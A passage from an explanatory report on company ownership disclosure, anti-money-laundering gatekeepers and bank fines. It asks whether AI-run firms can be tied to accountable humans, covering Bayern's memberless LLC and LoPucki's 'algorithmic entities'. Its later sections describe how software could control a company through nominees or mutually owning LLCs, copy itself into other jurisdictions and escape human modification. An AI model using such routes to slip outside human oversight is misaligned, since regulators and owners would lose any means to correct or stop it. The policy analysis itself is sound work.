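Most of this comes from the way Parliament wrote the law, not from lawbreaking. Of the 15,000 properties without a matching entry, 9,000 to 13,000 seemed to belong to companies that had failed to register, and bad data accounted for the rest. Meanwhile, the law lets an entity with no shareholder above the threshold report nobody. Trust details went to the government but stayed off the public register. In the worst case, an overseas company held the property as a trustee and did not have to tell Companies House for whom. Advani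 and colleagues found 18,000 such properties, and for 17,000 of them no part of the government had this information.

How bad the overall result looks depends on the register's purpose. Advani and colleagues wanted the public to know who benefits from each property. Ministers replied that the register was meant to identify the owners of the overseas entity, who may be different people, and that only the authorities needed to see trust data. The register did better by the ministers' standard, but essential information was still missing for 31 percent of properties. LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) reports that even law enforcement could not identify the true owners of 35 percent. The lower figure probably leaves out cases that the law did not cover.

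Advani and colleagues treated an entry as blank if it named only people with control, because those people may get no money from the property. But a regulator who needed a company to stop doing something would want to reach the person who controls it. A trustee can also be useful to a regulator, even if the beneficiaries stay hidden. The 71 percent figure therefore overstates the problem for someone looking for an accountable human. Properties with no entry, or with an entry that names no one, are a more serious worry.

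Advani and colleagues suggested some simple repairs, including lowering the ownership threshold from 25 to 5 percent and making owners state the size of their stakes. If an entry accounted for only 30 percent of a company, a reader could then ask who owned the rest. They also wanted the government to publish trust information, with exceptions for vulnerable people. The government later consulted on who should see it, according to the International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data*.

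The problem persisted in 2026. Tax Policy Associates' *Map showing UK properties owned by offshore companies* lets readers check whether a property's real owner is on record. *Transparency on paper, opacity in practice*, by the consultancy HKA, cites Tax Policy Associates' January 2026 estimate that offshore companies own nearly 100,000 properties in England and Wales, worth about £460 billion. The 2023 figure was 152,000, but the two analyses may count properties differently, so the drop isn't good evidence that offshore owners have sold their properties. HKA describes the same evasions as before: some owners never register, while others name a company or a trust, or state that they have no beneficial owner, which completes the form without identifying a person.

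### Did disclosure drive hidden buyers away?

A registry might also deter people who want to stay hidden. The United States tested this in its housing market. Mortgage lenders there must check who is behind a company that borrows to buy a home, but before 2016 a company that paid cash faced no such check. FinCEN then issued Geographic Targeting Orders to title insurers, which insure buyers against flaws in a property's ownership record. The orders made them report the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a loan, and only law enforcement could see the reports. The orders began in Manhattan and Miami-Dade County in March 2016 and spread to another twenty counties by 2018.

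Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used data on millions of home sales between 2014 and 2019 to test whether FinCEN's orders deterred buyers. Because FinCEN added counties in stages, they could compare changes in each newly targeted county with changes over the same months in places without an order. If the orders had deterred hidden buyers, companies' cash purchases should have fallen in the targeted counties relative to the others.

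The number of such purchases, their total value and their share of the market showed no lasting change. Collin and colleagues also looked for signs that buyers were avoiding the rule. Sales did not cluster just below the price at which reporting began. The method can detect such clustering, because in the same data sales did cluster below the price at which a New York property tax starts. Buyers also did not switch to trusts, which the orders did not cover, or to loans from dubious banks.

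An earlier study by Hundtofte and Rantala (2018) reported a large effect, a fall of about 70 percent in companies' cash purchases. Collin and colleagues used the same underlying data over a longer period and traced that result to a probable error in how the earlier study sorted buyers into companies and individuals. The fall disappeared when they corrected the error.

A test on the whole market could miss a real effect on a small group. If criminals made 5 percent of companies' cash purchases and the orders prevented half of those, the total would fall by only 2.5 percent, which normal swings in the housing market could easily hide. Collin and colleagues therefore looked separately at buyers more likely to be hiding something, such as new companies, companies from Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming, and companies set up by mass incorporation providers. These groups did not buy less overall either.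 This weakens the objection, although many honest buyers fall into the same categories.

Collin and colleagues think poor implementation is the more likely explanation. Title insurers may have complied only in part, and nobody validated the names they passed on. FinCEN had not visibly enforced the orders, and no seizure or criminal investigation had been publicly linked to the data. Buyers had therefore not seen anyone punished for giving a false name or investigated after giving a true one.

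*The impact of Treasury's pilot program*, a Brookings summary of the study, describes a case that went differently. Money launderers had made heavy use of Scottish limited partnerships, a type of British business with little public paperwork. When the government made these partnerships report their owners, new registrations fell by more than 70 percent almost immediately. The drop was so large and sudden that the new requirement very probably caused it. But the figure covers only one type of business, and some people who stopped forming Scottish partnerships presumably formed another type instead. Switching is easy before any money has moved. The American buyers, by contrast, wanted a particular house in Miami or Manhattan, and they seem to have decided that a report to FinCEN was no reason to give it up.

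Both cases measure deterrence, but a registry is also meant to help investigators. Police who already suspect a company can use a true entry to find its owner, even if the duty to file deterred no one. Collin and colleagues' sales data can't show how often this happened because they don't record whether police later read the reports.

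## What makes gatekeepers ask?

American title insurers had to report the people behind cash purchases, but nobody visibly enforced the rule. A rule requiring gatekeepers to find the humans behind AI-run firms could fail in the same way, so it matters whether outside pressure changes what gatekeepers do. In the shell-company emails, citing FATF's rule changed nothing, but naming the American tax authority had some effect, which hints that pressure can work. Real pressure is stronger than a mention in a customer's email. FATF can damage a country's standing with foreign banks until its government passes the required laws, and national regulators can fine banks that ignore those laws.

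### How a country gets onto a FATF list

FATF starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries read a country's laws, visit it, and grade both the laws and how well they work. A country that does badly may go to a FATF review group, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The country then has time to show progress, and if it improves too little, FATF publishes its name.

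Most of these countries go on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", and follow an action plan to fix specific faults. To get off the list, a country must pass an on-site inspection, after which FATF's members decide by consensus, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). The black list is for the worst cases. In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, FATF asks all countries to apply enhanced checks to business with black-listed countries and, in the most serious cases, countermeasures. By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions, named 112 and removed 85 of those after they made reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

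Grey listing carries no formal penalty, because FATF does not ask anyone to impose sanctions or even enhanced checks. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse argued that banks penalize listed countries anyway. In her account, regulators tell banks to look harder at risky customers without saying exactly who is risky, and the FATF list is a clear, credible signal that is easy to add to a bank's risk model. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop dealing with it. Local banks lose business, so they lobby their own government for stricter rules, which banks rarely do. The government then passes those rules to get the country off the list.

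In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) tested this on laws that make it a crime to fund terrorists. About 20 countries had a strong law of this kind in 2009, and more than 100 had one in 2015. Almost every country that FATF listed had one within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer than many listed countries. Among listed countries, those that depended most on cross-border banking adopted these laws fastest, as the theory predicts.

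The gap between listed and unlisted countries is too large to dismiss, but it exists partly because action plans commonly required such a law, so a country could hardly leave the list without one. That still counts as effective pressure, but it shows only that governments do what the plans require.

Whether banks punish listed countries is less certain. Morse found that listing reduced what foreign banks lent to banks in the country. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran the analysis and found that missing data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they put the other 37 back, the effect disappeared, and they found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds either. To restore those countries, they had to drop statistical controls such as inflation and growth. That is a weakness, but dropping the same controls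 from the ten-country sample had barely changed Morse's result, so their criticism looks sound to that extent.

Both findings could be true. A government may rush through a law because its bankers fear a loss that usually doesn't come, and Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that people in the field may hold outdated beliefs about what the lists do. Slower payments could also hurt local banks without showing up in national totals. The lists seem to lead reliably to new laws, but it is much less certain that they make providers ask for a passport, since FATF's grades barely predicted how providers answered the researchers' emails.

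### Why small offshore centres tightened first

Providers in tax havens asked for certified identification nearly three times as often as those in OECD countries. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, Sharman explains this by arguing that a blacklist marks a place as a bad actor, and local businesses then push for reform because they fear losing money. The threat of a FATF listing can be enough to prompt reform in a financial centre that depends on large, respectable institutions, because those clients care about their own reputations and may leave before the centre is listed.

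FATF's first lists included many such places. In 2000 its members reviewed jurisdictions they considered a problem and within four months listed 16, including the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. They added eight the next year. FATF had removed them all by 2006 and then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund objected. But the centres had learned how vulnerable they were to being listed. The Bahamian central bank, which paid for the test of its own banks described earlier, also runs a yearly research conference on money laundering. Morse sees this as part of an effort to repair the country's reputation.

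Large economies had much less to fear, because foreign banks lose little by closing their accounts in Nassau but can't easily do without New York or London. Afronomicslaw (2024) notes that FATF had never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, all of which it counts among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy. GI-ACE adds that the OECD countries, whose practice fell furthest short of their laws, had the most influence over the rules and, in theory, the most money to enforce them.

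Dependence on foreign banks explains the pattern better than favoritism by FATF does. Morse's examples of listed countries include Greece and the Philippines, both American allies, and FATF threatened to suspend Turkey, one of its own members, for moving too slowly on terrorist financing.

FATF has since tried to make the process easier on poor countries. FATF (2024) announced changes that could give the least developed countries two years under observation before any listing, and expected them to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. This is fairer, but it doesn't give FATF any more leverage over the United States. Someone forming an AI-run firm in Delaware would be using one of the company registries FATF has the least influence over.

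### Three banks that did not check

National regulators can apply pressure more directly. Banks have paid large fines for weak checks, and the published cases show how a bank with written procedures, trained staff and a compliance department can still fail to find out who its customers are. Three of these cases involve Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank; TD Bank, the American arm of a big Canadian bank; and Monzo, a British bank that operates through a phone app.

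| | Danske, Estonian branch | TD Bank | Monzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Knew too little about its foreign customers' owners and money | Left most payments without automatic monitoring | Skipped identity checks on many business owners and address checks on many personal customers |
| Duration | 2007 to 2015 | January 2014 to October 2023 | October 2018 to August 2020, then breaches of a restriction until June 2022 |
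| Who raised the alarm | Estonia's regulator from 2007; an employee in late 2013 | Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors, repeatedly | Britain's regulator in 2017 and again in 2020 |
| Penalty | About $2.06 billion (2022) | About $3.1 billion (2024) | £21.1 million (2025) |

**Danske** acquired its Estonian business in 2007 as part of a Finnish bank. The branch served about 10,000 non-resident customers over nine years, many from Russia and other former Soviet countries, and about €200 billion flowed through their accounts. These figures come from Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned from a law firm that also advised it on other matters. The branch ran its own computer system and kept many of its files in Estonian or Russian, so headquarters in Copenhagen could see little of what it did. In 2008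 Danske dropped a plan to move the branch onto the group's system because it would cost too much. Investigators later examined 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, and found the vast majority suspicious, while the branch itself had reported 653.

Danske had plenty of warning about its Estonian branch. In 2007 the Estonian regulator criticised the branch, and Russia's central bank passed on a tip about possible tax evasion and money laundering worth billions of roubles a month. According to Eesti Pank, Estonia's central bank, the Estonian regulator reported its findings to its Danish counterparts in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. A bank that handled the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship in 2013 over money-laundering concerns. Headquarters accepted that the controls had failed only after an employee blew the whistle late that year and internal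 auditors confirmed the problem. Even then, Danske took until the end of 2015 to close the business.

The American charge against Danske was about lying to other gatekeepers. American banks had asked the right questions about its customers and controls before handling its dollar payments, but they depended on Danske for the answers, and Danske misled them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks* reports that $160 billion went through those banks and that branch employees helped customers hide behind shell companies. Of the total penalty, $678 million went to Denmark, according to Retail Banker International (2023).

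Monitoring transactions is supposed to be something banks can do and incorporation providers can't, but **TD Bank** limited its monitoring to save money. Its executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, worth about $18.3 trillion, went without automatic monitoring.

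Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. One of them put over $470 million through accounts in the names of nominees, much of it in large cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Staff noticed, and Fortune (2024) quotes one manager's email to another: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." TD had to pay fines, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN according to ICIJ (2024), and accept an outside monitor for three years and a limit on its assets. The limit may worry other bankers more than the fines, since a bank can pay a fine and keep growing.

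Monzo wanted to open accounts quickly, so it kept questions to new customers to a minimum to avoid what it called "friction". It grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to 5.8 million in 2022. In early 2019 it stopped requiring an address check. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025) records that customers then gave addresses such as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. Monzo had decided that a failed address check was a poor sign of criminality after finding that about 20 percent of its existing customers had failed one. But the figure was 47 percent among customers it already considered higher risk, so the check did provide some information about risk.

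Monzo was legally required to check the owners of its business customers, but its procedures did not provide for checking all of them. It later had to verify about 19,200 business owners and controllers whom it had missed. For anyone trying to find the human behind a company, this failure is more serious than the widely reported palace address, which Monzo was not legally required to check. The FCA also told Monzo in August 2020 to stop taking on high-risk customers, but Monzo opened 33,039 accounts in breach of that order over the next two years. The fine, after a 30 percent discount for settling, was about 6 percent of Monzo's revenue for the year to March 2023.

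### What the fines can and cannot do

In all three cases, somebody with authority knew about the weakness years before the penalty. Danske pleaded guilty 15 years after its first clear warning. Monzo paid its fine more than seven years after the FCA first wrote to it about thin customer information. An executive who saves money on checks today may well have left by the time the company is fined, and the shareholders pay the fine.

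A test customer who gave Buckingham Palace as their address could have found the gap at Monzo in an afternoon. The FCA used supervisory letters, a formal outside review and a long investigation. Those methods are a slow way to find out that a bank has stopped asking a question, but they can establish legal responsibility, which a test cannot.

These cases reveal little about how common such failures are, because regulators publish reports only on banks where they occurred. The email experiments provide better evidence that supervision helps, since incorporation providers, which face few fines, did worse than banks. But banks differ from small incorporation firms in many other ways, so fines may explain only part of that gap.

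Britain's FCA continues to penalise banks for weak financial-crime controls. The Monzo penalty was its tenth of this kind in four years. HSF Kramer (2025), a law firm, reports that 75 of the regulator's 130 open enforcement cases in July 2025 concerned financial crime.

In 2026, FinCEN mostly reduced what American banks and companies must find out or report about owners, while the European Union tightened its requirements. Banks in the United States can still face large penalties, as TD did.

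Besides drafting standards, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is due to begin directly supervising about 40 of the riskiest cross-border financial firms in 2028. The Danske case shows why this could help. Estonia's regulator could see the problem, Denmark's was responsible for the group, and five warnings from one to the other did not resolve it. A single supervisor would at least have had both the information and the responsibility. Incorporation providers will stay under national supervisors, with AMLA only coordinating, so the change will affect these weaker gatekeepers less.

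The difference would matter for a company that opened an account under human management and later handed its decisions to an AI system. A European bank would eventually have to update its file on the company, while an American bank might never do so.

### Is the whole system worth its cost?

Ronald Pol, a researcher and critic of anti-money-laundering policy, thinks the policy achieves almost nothing. In 2020 he estimated that criminals generate about $3 trillion a year, that authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, and that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. On these figures, authorities intercept about 0.1% of criminal proceeds, and businesses spend about $100 for each dollar intercepted. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his estimates with approval.

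All these numbers are rough. Pol acknowledges in the abstract, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), that the data are poorly validated. Morse puts compliance costs at $31–32 billion for financial institutions in the United States and Canada. Those two countries produce more than a quarter of the world's output, so scaling up by output would give a world total closer to $115 billion. This crude estimate leaves out businesses other than financial institutions. But even this lower total is nearly 40 times what the authorities recover, so the system would probably still do badly on Pol's measure if the data were better.

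The more important objection is that seizures measure only the money that criminals tried to move and lost, not the crimes that people gave up on because they could not see how to spend the proceeds. If the rules prevented crimes that would have brought in another $150 billion, or 5 percent of Pol's total, the benefit would be 50 times the amount seized, and none of it would appear in his ratio. When Pol made a similar argument in New Zealand, Suzanne Snively, the head of Transparency International's local branch, replied that nobody should expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, and that the rules had at least raised awareness of corruption (RNZ 2018).

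Deterrence is a fair reply, but anyone can claim it for any policy, and the evidence for it is thin. Disclosure seems to have driven people away from Scottish partnerships but had no visible effect on hidden buyers of American homes. Morse says that countries that adopt a comprehensive law against terrorist financing later suffer fewer and less deadly attacks, but she adds that they may have been taking other precautions at the same time. Pol saw no material difference between the criminal money intercepted by Britain, which applied the rules to lawyers and accountants, and by Australia, which did not, though two countries are too few to settle much. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) reach a similar but more measured conclusion, that the American system is expensive and seems far from effective, though its effects are hard to measure.

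Seizures matter little for AI-run firms, because a regulator who wants to reach the person behind one needs a true name on file, and a bank can supply that without any money being confiscated. Better measures would be the share of gatekeepers who ask for a name and the share of answers they get that are true. Pol's point that governments rarely check whether a rule is working before they add another does apply here. A duty to identify the humans behind AI-run firms would add to compliance costs that are already large, and most of the firms paying them would be honest.

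### When banks drop everyone who looks risky

A bank under pressure to know its customers can ask them more questions or drop them. Dropping a whole class of lawful customers because some might cause trouble is called de-risking, and it is often cheaper than asking.

Suppose a small account earns a bank *m* a year, extra checks on it cost *k*, and there is a chance *r* that the customer is a criminal and costs the bank *F* in fines and legal fees. The account is worth keeping only if *m* is greater than *k* + *rF*. With earnings of $500, checks at $300 and a possible loss of $100,000, the bank breaks even when one customer in 500 is a criminal. If one in 200 is, the bank loses money on the group and may close all 200 accounts, 199 of them lawful. Raising the fine makes this worse unless the bank has an affordable way to tell the customers apart.

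Whole countries have gone through this. Morse says Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now often have one regional bank each, which can charge more. Vanuatu and Nauru lost their banking links altogether for a time. Money-laundering rules were only one cause. New capital requirements after the 2008 financial crisis also made small markets less attractive. But FATF's lists probably add to the problem, because other lists follow them. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* found that 88 percent of the countries FATF had listed were also on the EU's list of high-risk countries, for which EU law does require enhanced checks. A grey listing can therefore make it more expensive for migrant workers to send money home, even though it doesn't formally require banks to do anything.

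AI-run firms would be easy to treat the same way. Many would be new and small, with few staff and no premises, which already makes a company look like a shell. If regulators announced that they would hold banks responsible for failing to find the human in charge, a cautious bank might refuse any applicant that said AI systems made its operating decisions, rather than work out whether a capable person was supervising them. Ordinary companies that had automated their purchasing or pricing might lose accounts too, because the bank would have no obvious way to separate them from AI-run firms.

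Such a policy would also give applicants a reason to hide their use of AI. A bank usually learns how a company makes its decisions by asking, so an owner who expected a refusal would describe the business as a software consultancy and leave out the AI. Others would go to a less careful bank or a payment firm. The banks with the best compliance departments would then know the least about AI-run firms, and owners who answered honestly would not get accounts.

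Banks would have less reason to do this if regulators said in advance what counted as enough, for instance which person to identify and what evidence of that person's authority to keep on file. This would lower both *k* and the bank's fear of *F*. Better information about individual customers would also help. Morse describes a German company that sells banks a risk rating for each foreign bank they deal with, so that they don't have to avoid every bank in Iraq because of a few. A comparable rating for AI-run firms would need something to measure, and bank forms that record the owner's name currently have no space for who, or what, makes the decisions.

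## Does the person named on the forms have to be the one who runs the company?

The person named on the forms does not have to run the company. A bank asks for a company's owners and sometimes for a manager, but company law generally lets those people leave the decisions to someone else or to software. How much this matters for an AI-run firm depends on who is named. The people named may be the real owners, who have handed the work to an AI system, or nominees, who make no decisions. If the firm has no human owner, any name on the forms belongs to a hired agent or an invented person.

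| | Real owners disclosed | Nominee in front | No human owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Finds real people | Finds a real person | Finds a hired agent, a false identity or nobody |
| Ownership check | Finds the true owners | Finds the true owner only if somebody reveals the arrangement | Finds a blank, a circle of companies or a lie |
| Who decides from day to day | The AI system | The AI system | The AI system |
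| Can the named person change what the firm does? | Yes | Only until the client removes them | No |

### When the owners tell the truth

Suppose Ana, the director and largest owner of Alder Ltd, and its other owners have handed the company's daily decisions to an AI system. They answer honestly when Alder applies for a bank account. The bank records the same people it would have recorded before the handover, and nothing in Alder's payments looks odd. Alder passes every check even though no human directs its daily operations.

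Regulators should still worry less about Alder than about a firm with a nominee or no owner. They can find Ana, who has the votes to replace the AI system or switch it off. Her legal responsibility is more limited, since a shareholder normally risks only the money she put in, and a director answers mainly to the company for neglecting her duties. And if she stopped reading the system's reports a year ago, she may not know what needs changing.

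Some legal scholars want AI systems to work through companies like this. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The law could then connect an AI's actions to the company's human owner. The A-corp would also own the computing power and other resources its AIs need, which would give them a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Arbel and co-authors expect such companies to become coherent over time and to respond rationally to the threat of liability. That seems plausible for a firm with a lot to lose, but less so for one with $500 in the bank. The link to a human also depends on the owner's name on file being accurate.

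### One director, 1,200 companies

The main official study of hidden ownership is *The Puppet Masters* (2011), by Emile van der Does de Willebois and colleagues at the Stolen Asset Recovery (StAR) Initiative, a partnership between the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They collected 150 cases of large-scale corruption, with total proceeds of about $56.4 billion. The cases involved senior officials and went back to 1980, according to a StAR fact sheet (2021). In the vast majority, someone had misused a company to hide the money trail, and the money was in a bank account. The team also used questionnaires, interviews and its own mystery shopping.

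The World Bank's *Greater transparency needed to uncover flows of criminal funds* (2011), the press release for the study, said that most large-scale corruption cases involve legal entities that conceal ownership. The study's 150 cases can't establish that, because the team included only cases in which a company or similar body had helped to hide the owner. They are better used as evidence of how concealment works.

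The study, as quoted in LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), also found that front men usually confess and cooperate when the police come for them, unlike professional service providers. But a front man who gets his instructions by email may not be able to tell the police whether a person or software wrote them.

ICIJ's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012), an investigation with the *Guardian* and the BBC, identified 28 nominee directors, most of them British, who fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. ICIJ also reported that company records listed a British woman on the Caribbean island of Nevis as a director of more than 1,200 companies. LoPucki cites a *Guardian* count of two people with more than 4,000 companies each.

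A director who worked full time, about 2,000 hours a year, and divided that time evenly could give each of 1,200 companies 100 minutes a year, or each of 4,000 companies half an hour. Nobody can run a business in that time. These directors were extreme cases, and many of their clients may have wanted only privacy. But their workloads show that a company could have a real, named director whom nobody expected to run it. Vince Cable, then Britain's business secretary, promised to look into possible abuses, according to Tax Journal (2012).

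LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, looked at the contracts such directors sign. In his examples, the nominee acts only on the client's instructions and resigns on request. Some nominees also give the client a power of attorney, which lets the client act in the nominee's place. A nominee who agreed to these terms could not serve as an accountable human for an AI-run firm. The authorities could identify and perhaps punish the nominee, but if the nominee tried to change what the firm did, the client could replace them within days.

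A KYC check does not easily expose a nominee arrangement. The passport is genuine, the nominee does hold the post, and the bank learns who gives the orders only if somebody tells it. A register that anyone can search by name would help more, since a bank could see that its applicant's director is also a director of 1,199 other companies.

### What a nominee can be held liable for

The law treats a nominee like any other director. According to LoPucki, directors in virtually every country must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, whoever appointed them. A director who signs whatever they are sent is therefore breaking the law. But LoPucki cites several commentators who say nominees mostly serve the people who appointed them.

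Nominees get away with it partly because a director owes this duty mainly to the company. The person who gives the nominee orders usually controls the company and has no wish to sue the nominee for obeying. If the company fails, a liquidator may sue, but the nominee may have little money compared with what the company owes. A cheated customer usually has a claim against the company, but has a claim against the director personally only in narrower circumstances, such as fraud.

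Some laws can hold people other than the nominee responsible. British law recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors are accustomed to follow, and Australia and New Zealand have similar rules. In American states that follow the Model Business Corporation Act, if shareholders agree to limit the board's powers, whoever receives those powers also takes on the directors' liability. In Germany, shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence let an ineligible person run the company must compensate it for the resulting damage.

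All of these rules are meant to identify a person behind the director, which works if there is a hidden human owner. An owner who sets an AI system's goals and makes the nominee obey it can reasonably count as the person giving the instructions. That is harder to argue if the owner only told the system to make money. If the company has no owner, the nominee is the only human left, and the rules identify no one behind the nominee because software is not a person in law.

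India places more legal responsibility on the people named on the forms. A limited liability partnership there must have at least two "designated partners", who are liable for every penalty imposed on the partnership under the act that governs it. The authorities therefore have somebody to punish, though LoPucki points out that the designated partners' duties are clerical and include no control over the business.

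Whether such liability would discourage nominees depends on the kind of penalty. If each company has a 1 percent chance a year of bringing its director a $20,000 fine, the director can cover the risk by charging every client another $200 a year. If the same 1 percent risk were of a ban on holding any directorship, somebody with one company would probably last for decades, but somebody with 1,200 would run into about 12 such penalties a year and would almost certainly lose the whole business within months. Bans would therefore discourage mass nominees more than a cousin or an employee who lends their name to a single firm.

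### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law doesn't require an owner. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposed giving software control of a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC are its "members", and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. Lawmakers designed LLCs to let members set these rules almost however they like.

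Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps by which a founder could leave software in control of an LLC. The founder forms the LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines, transfers the software and its equipment to the company, and then leaves. If the company survives the founder's departure, it is still a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court as the software determines. Courts therefore don't have to recognise the software itself as a person.

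Bayern says his argument covers only these basic legal abilities, not constitutional rights for machines. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated. His examples include an online service that brokers cloud storage, though it would need some way to hire a lawyer, or it would lose every lawsuit by failing to appear in court.

State laws differ on what happens to an LLC after its last member leaves. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. The Nevada statute, as published by FindLaw, gives 180 days "or such other period" as the company's documents provide. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to begin without members and, according to Bayern, sets no default deadline.

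Bayern also offers two fallbacks in case a court requires the LLC to have members. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member, or the company could have human members who can never act, such as 1,000 strangers of whom 990 must agree to any change. Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands who have no power. The two hardly differ for anyone looking for an accountable human.

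If two LLCs own each other, a bank tracing their owners would never reach a human. Banks in Europe and America would still need a manager's name, and an ownerless company would have no real person to name. KYC checks can't stop such a company from existing, but to get a bank account it would have to hire a human as manager, which in practice means a nominee, or invent one, which is fraud.

The founder might also keep a share of the profits but have no vote. If that share were 25 percent or more, the European regulation would count the founder as a beneficial owner. The bank would then have on file the real name of someone who could not change anything the company did.

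### Would a court allow it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes. New York's act defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He adds that the statutes refer throughout to members and managers who run the company, and that legislators plainly had humans in mind. On this view, courts would reject a technical reading that produced an absurd result.

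Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same act describes situations in which an LLC without members does not dissolve. Companies have also managed other companies for decades, so a reference to "him or her" can't mean that every manager is human. Bayern's argument about definitions is the stronger one. But the provisions he cites mostly deal with short gaps, such as a company waiting for its first member, which is very different from a company that never intends to have one. LoPucki, who fears ownerless companies, also finds the memberless reading questionable, though he thinks the pair of LLCs that own each other would work.

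Even if a court found that the company had dissolved, the company could still sue, sell its property and pay its debts during the winding-up period that follows. Bayern notes that this period can last years.

Bayern also asks how the matter would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and he doubts that undoing the sale would be fair to anyone. But a court could instead order the company to sell the house and pay its creditors, leaving past transactions alone.

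The bigger obstacle is finding somebody to bring the case. Courts can dissolve an LLC that has become unworkable, but they rarely do, and it is usually a member who asks. A company without members has nobody inside it to ask. The state can also dissolve an LLC, and under the uniform act an operating agreement can't remove the provisions on dissolution by a court or by the state. But operating agreements are private, so officials may not know that a company has no members.

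### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki accepts most of Bayern's legal analysis but reaches the opposite conclusion about safety. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if software makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the software. Alder would not qualify, because Ana can step in. His argument has five premises.

**A company gives software a lawful identity.** A program that extorts ransom payments can collect money without a company, but it can't easily rent an office, sue a debtor or deal with legitimate businesses. It could pose as a human, but that requires fraud and may be discovered at any time. Companies routinely send different people to different meetings, so software acting through a company could do the same without seeming strange.

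LoPucki also thinks that removing the humans makes the company more dangerous, because software may lack sympathy, doesn't fear prison, and can copy itself. Bayern had argued that an ownerless company can do little that software couldn't already do with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that a collaborator usually has limits and can be threatened by the police. He is right, but a human owner who isn't paying attention is less of a check. He also concedes that penalties could deter such a company from particular methods, if not from its goals, so there is still some room for the liability that Arbel and co-authors rely on.

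**The law almost everywhere allows them to be different people.** LoPucki tested Delaware law by forming a company there, BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document says that it has no board of directors and that an LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the filing. It later accepted an annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the company as in good standing. A court might still object, even though the registry did not.

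LoPucki then examined eight places outside the United States. All of them required a company to have members or shareholders from the start, though these could be other companies. Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and Switzerland also required a human in at least one post, while the Cayman Islands and the Ras Al Khaimah free zone in the United Arab Emirates did not. He argues that in most of the six that did, the human can be an agent who just follows instructions. So outside the United States, his claim that software can lawfully have exclusive control depends largely on nominees.

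**Companies can move.** Six of the eight places had at least one way for a company to come under their law and one way to leave it, while China and Japan had neither. Software can also be copied into a new company somewhere else. LoPucki imagines ten countries that each have a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities, and says that an entity with a copy in each could expect to survive in one. That is an average, and if the countries decide independently, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten adopt the ban and no copy survives. Coordinating the bans would raise that chance.

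**Governments can't tell who controls a company.** LoPucki bases this claim on the shell-company experiments and a case from Sharman's early solo audit. Sharman set up a Nevada company with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, and the incorporation papers did not mention him. LoPucki concludes that algorithmic entities would have little trouble finding a willing provider, and adds that founders can skip providers and file directly with the government. His account still describes the United States well, but it fits Britain less well since identity checks began there.

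Stock-market rules are an exception. Anyone who controls more than 5 percent of an American public company's shares must disclose it, and LoPucki thinks an algorithmic entity could hide its control of such a company only by committing securities fraud.

**Competition for registrations prevents reform.** A company can do business in one place while remaining under the company law of another, where it registered. Governments earn fees from registrations, and these fees supplied about 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. LoPucki argues that if one government tightens its rules, founders will register elsewhere, so the competition will end with hardly any rules. Reyes (2021) describes American states changing their business law to accommodate companies run by code, which fits this account.

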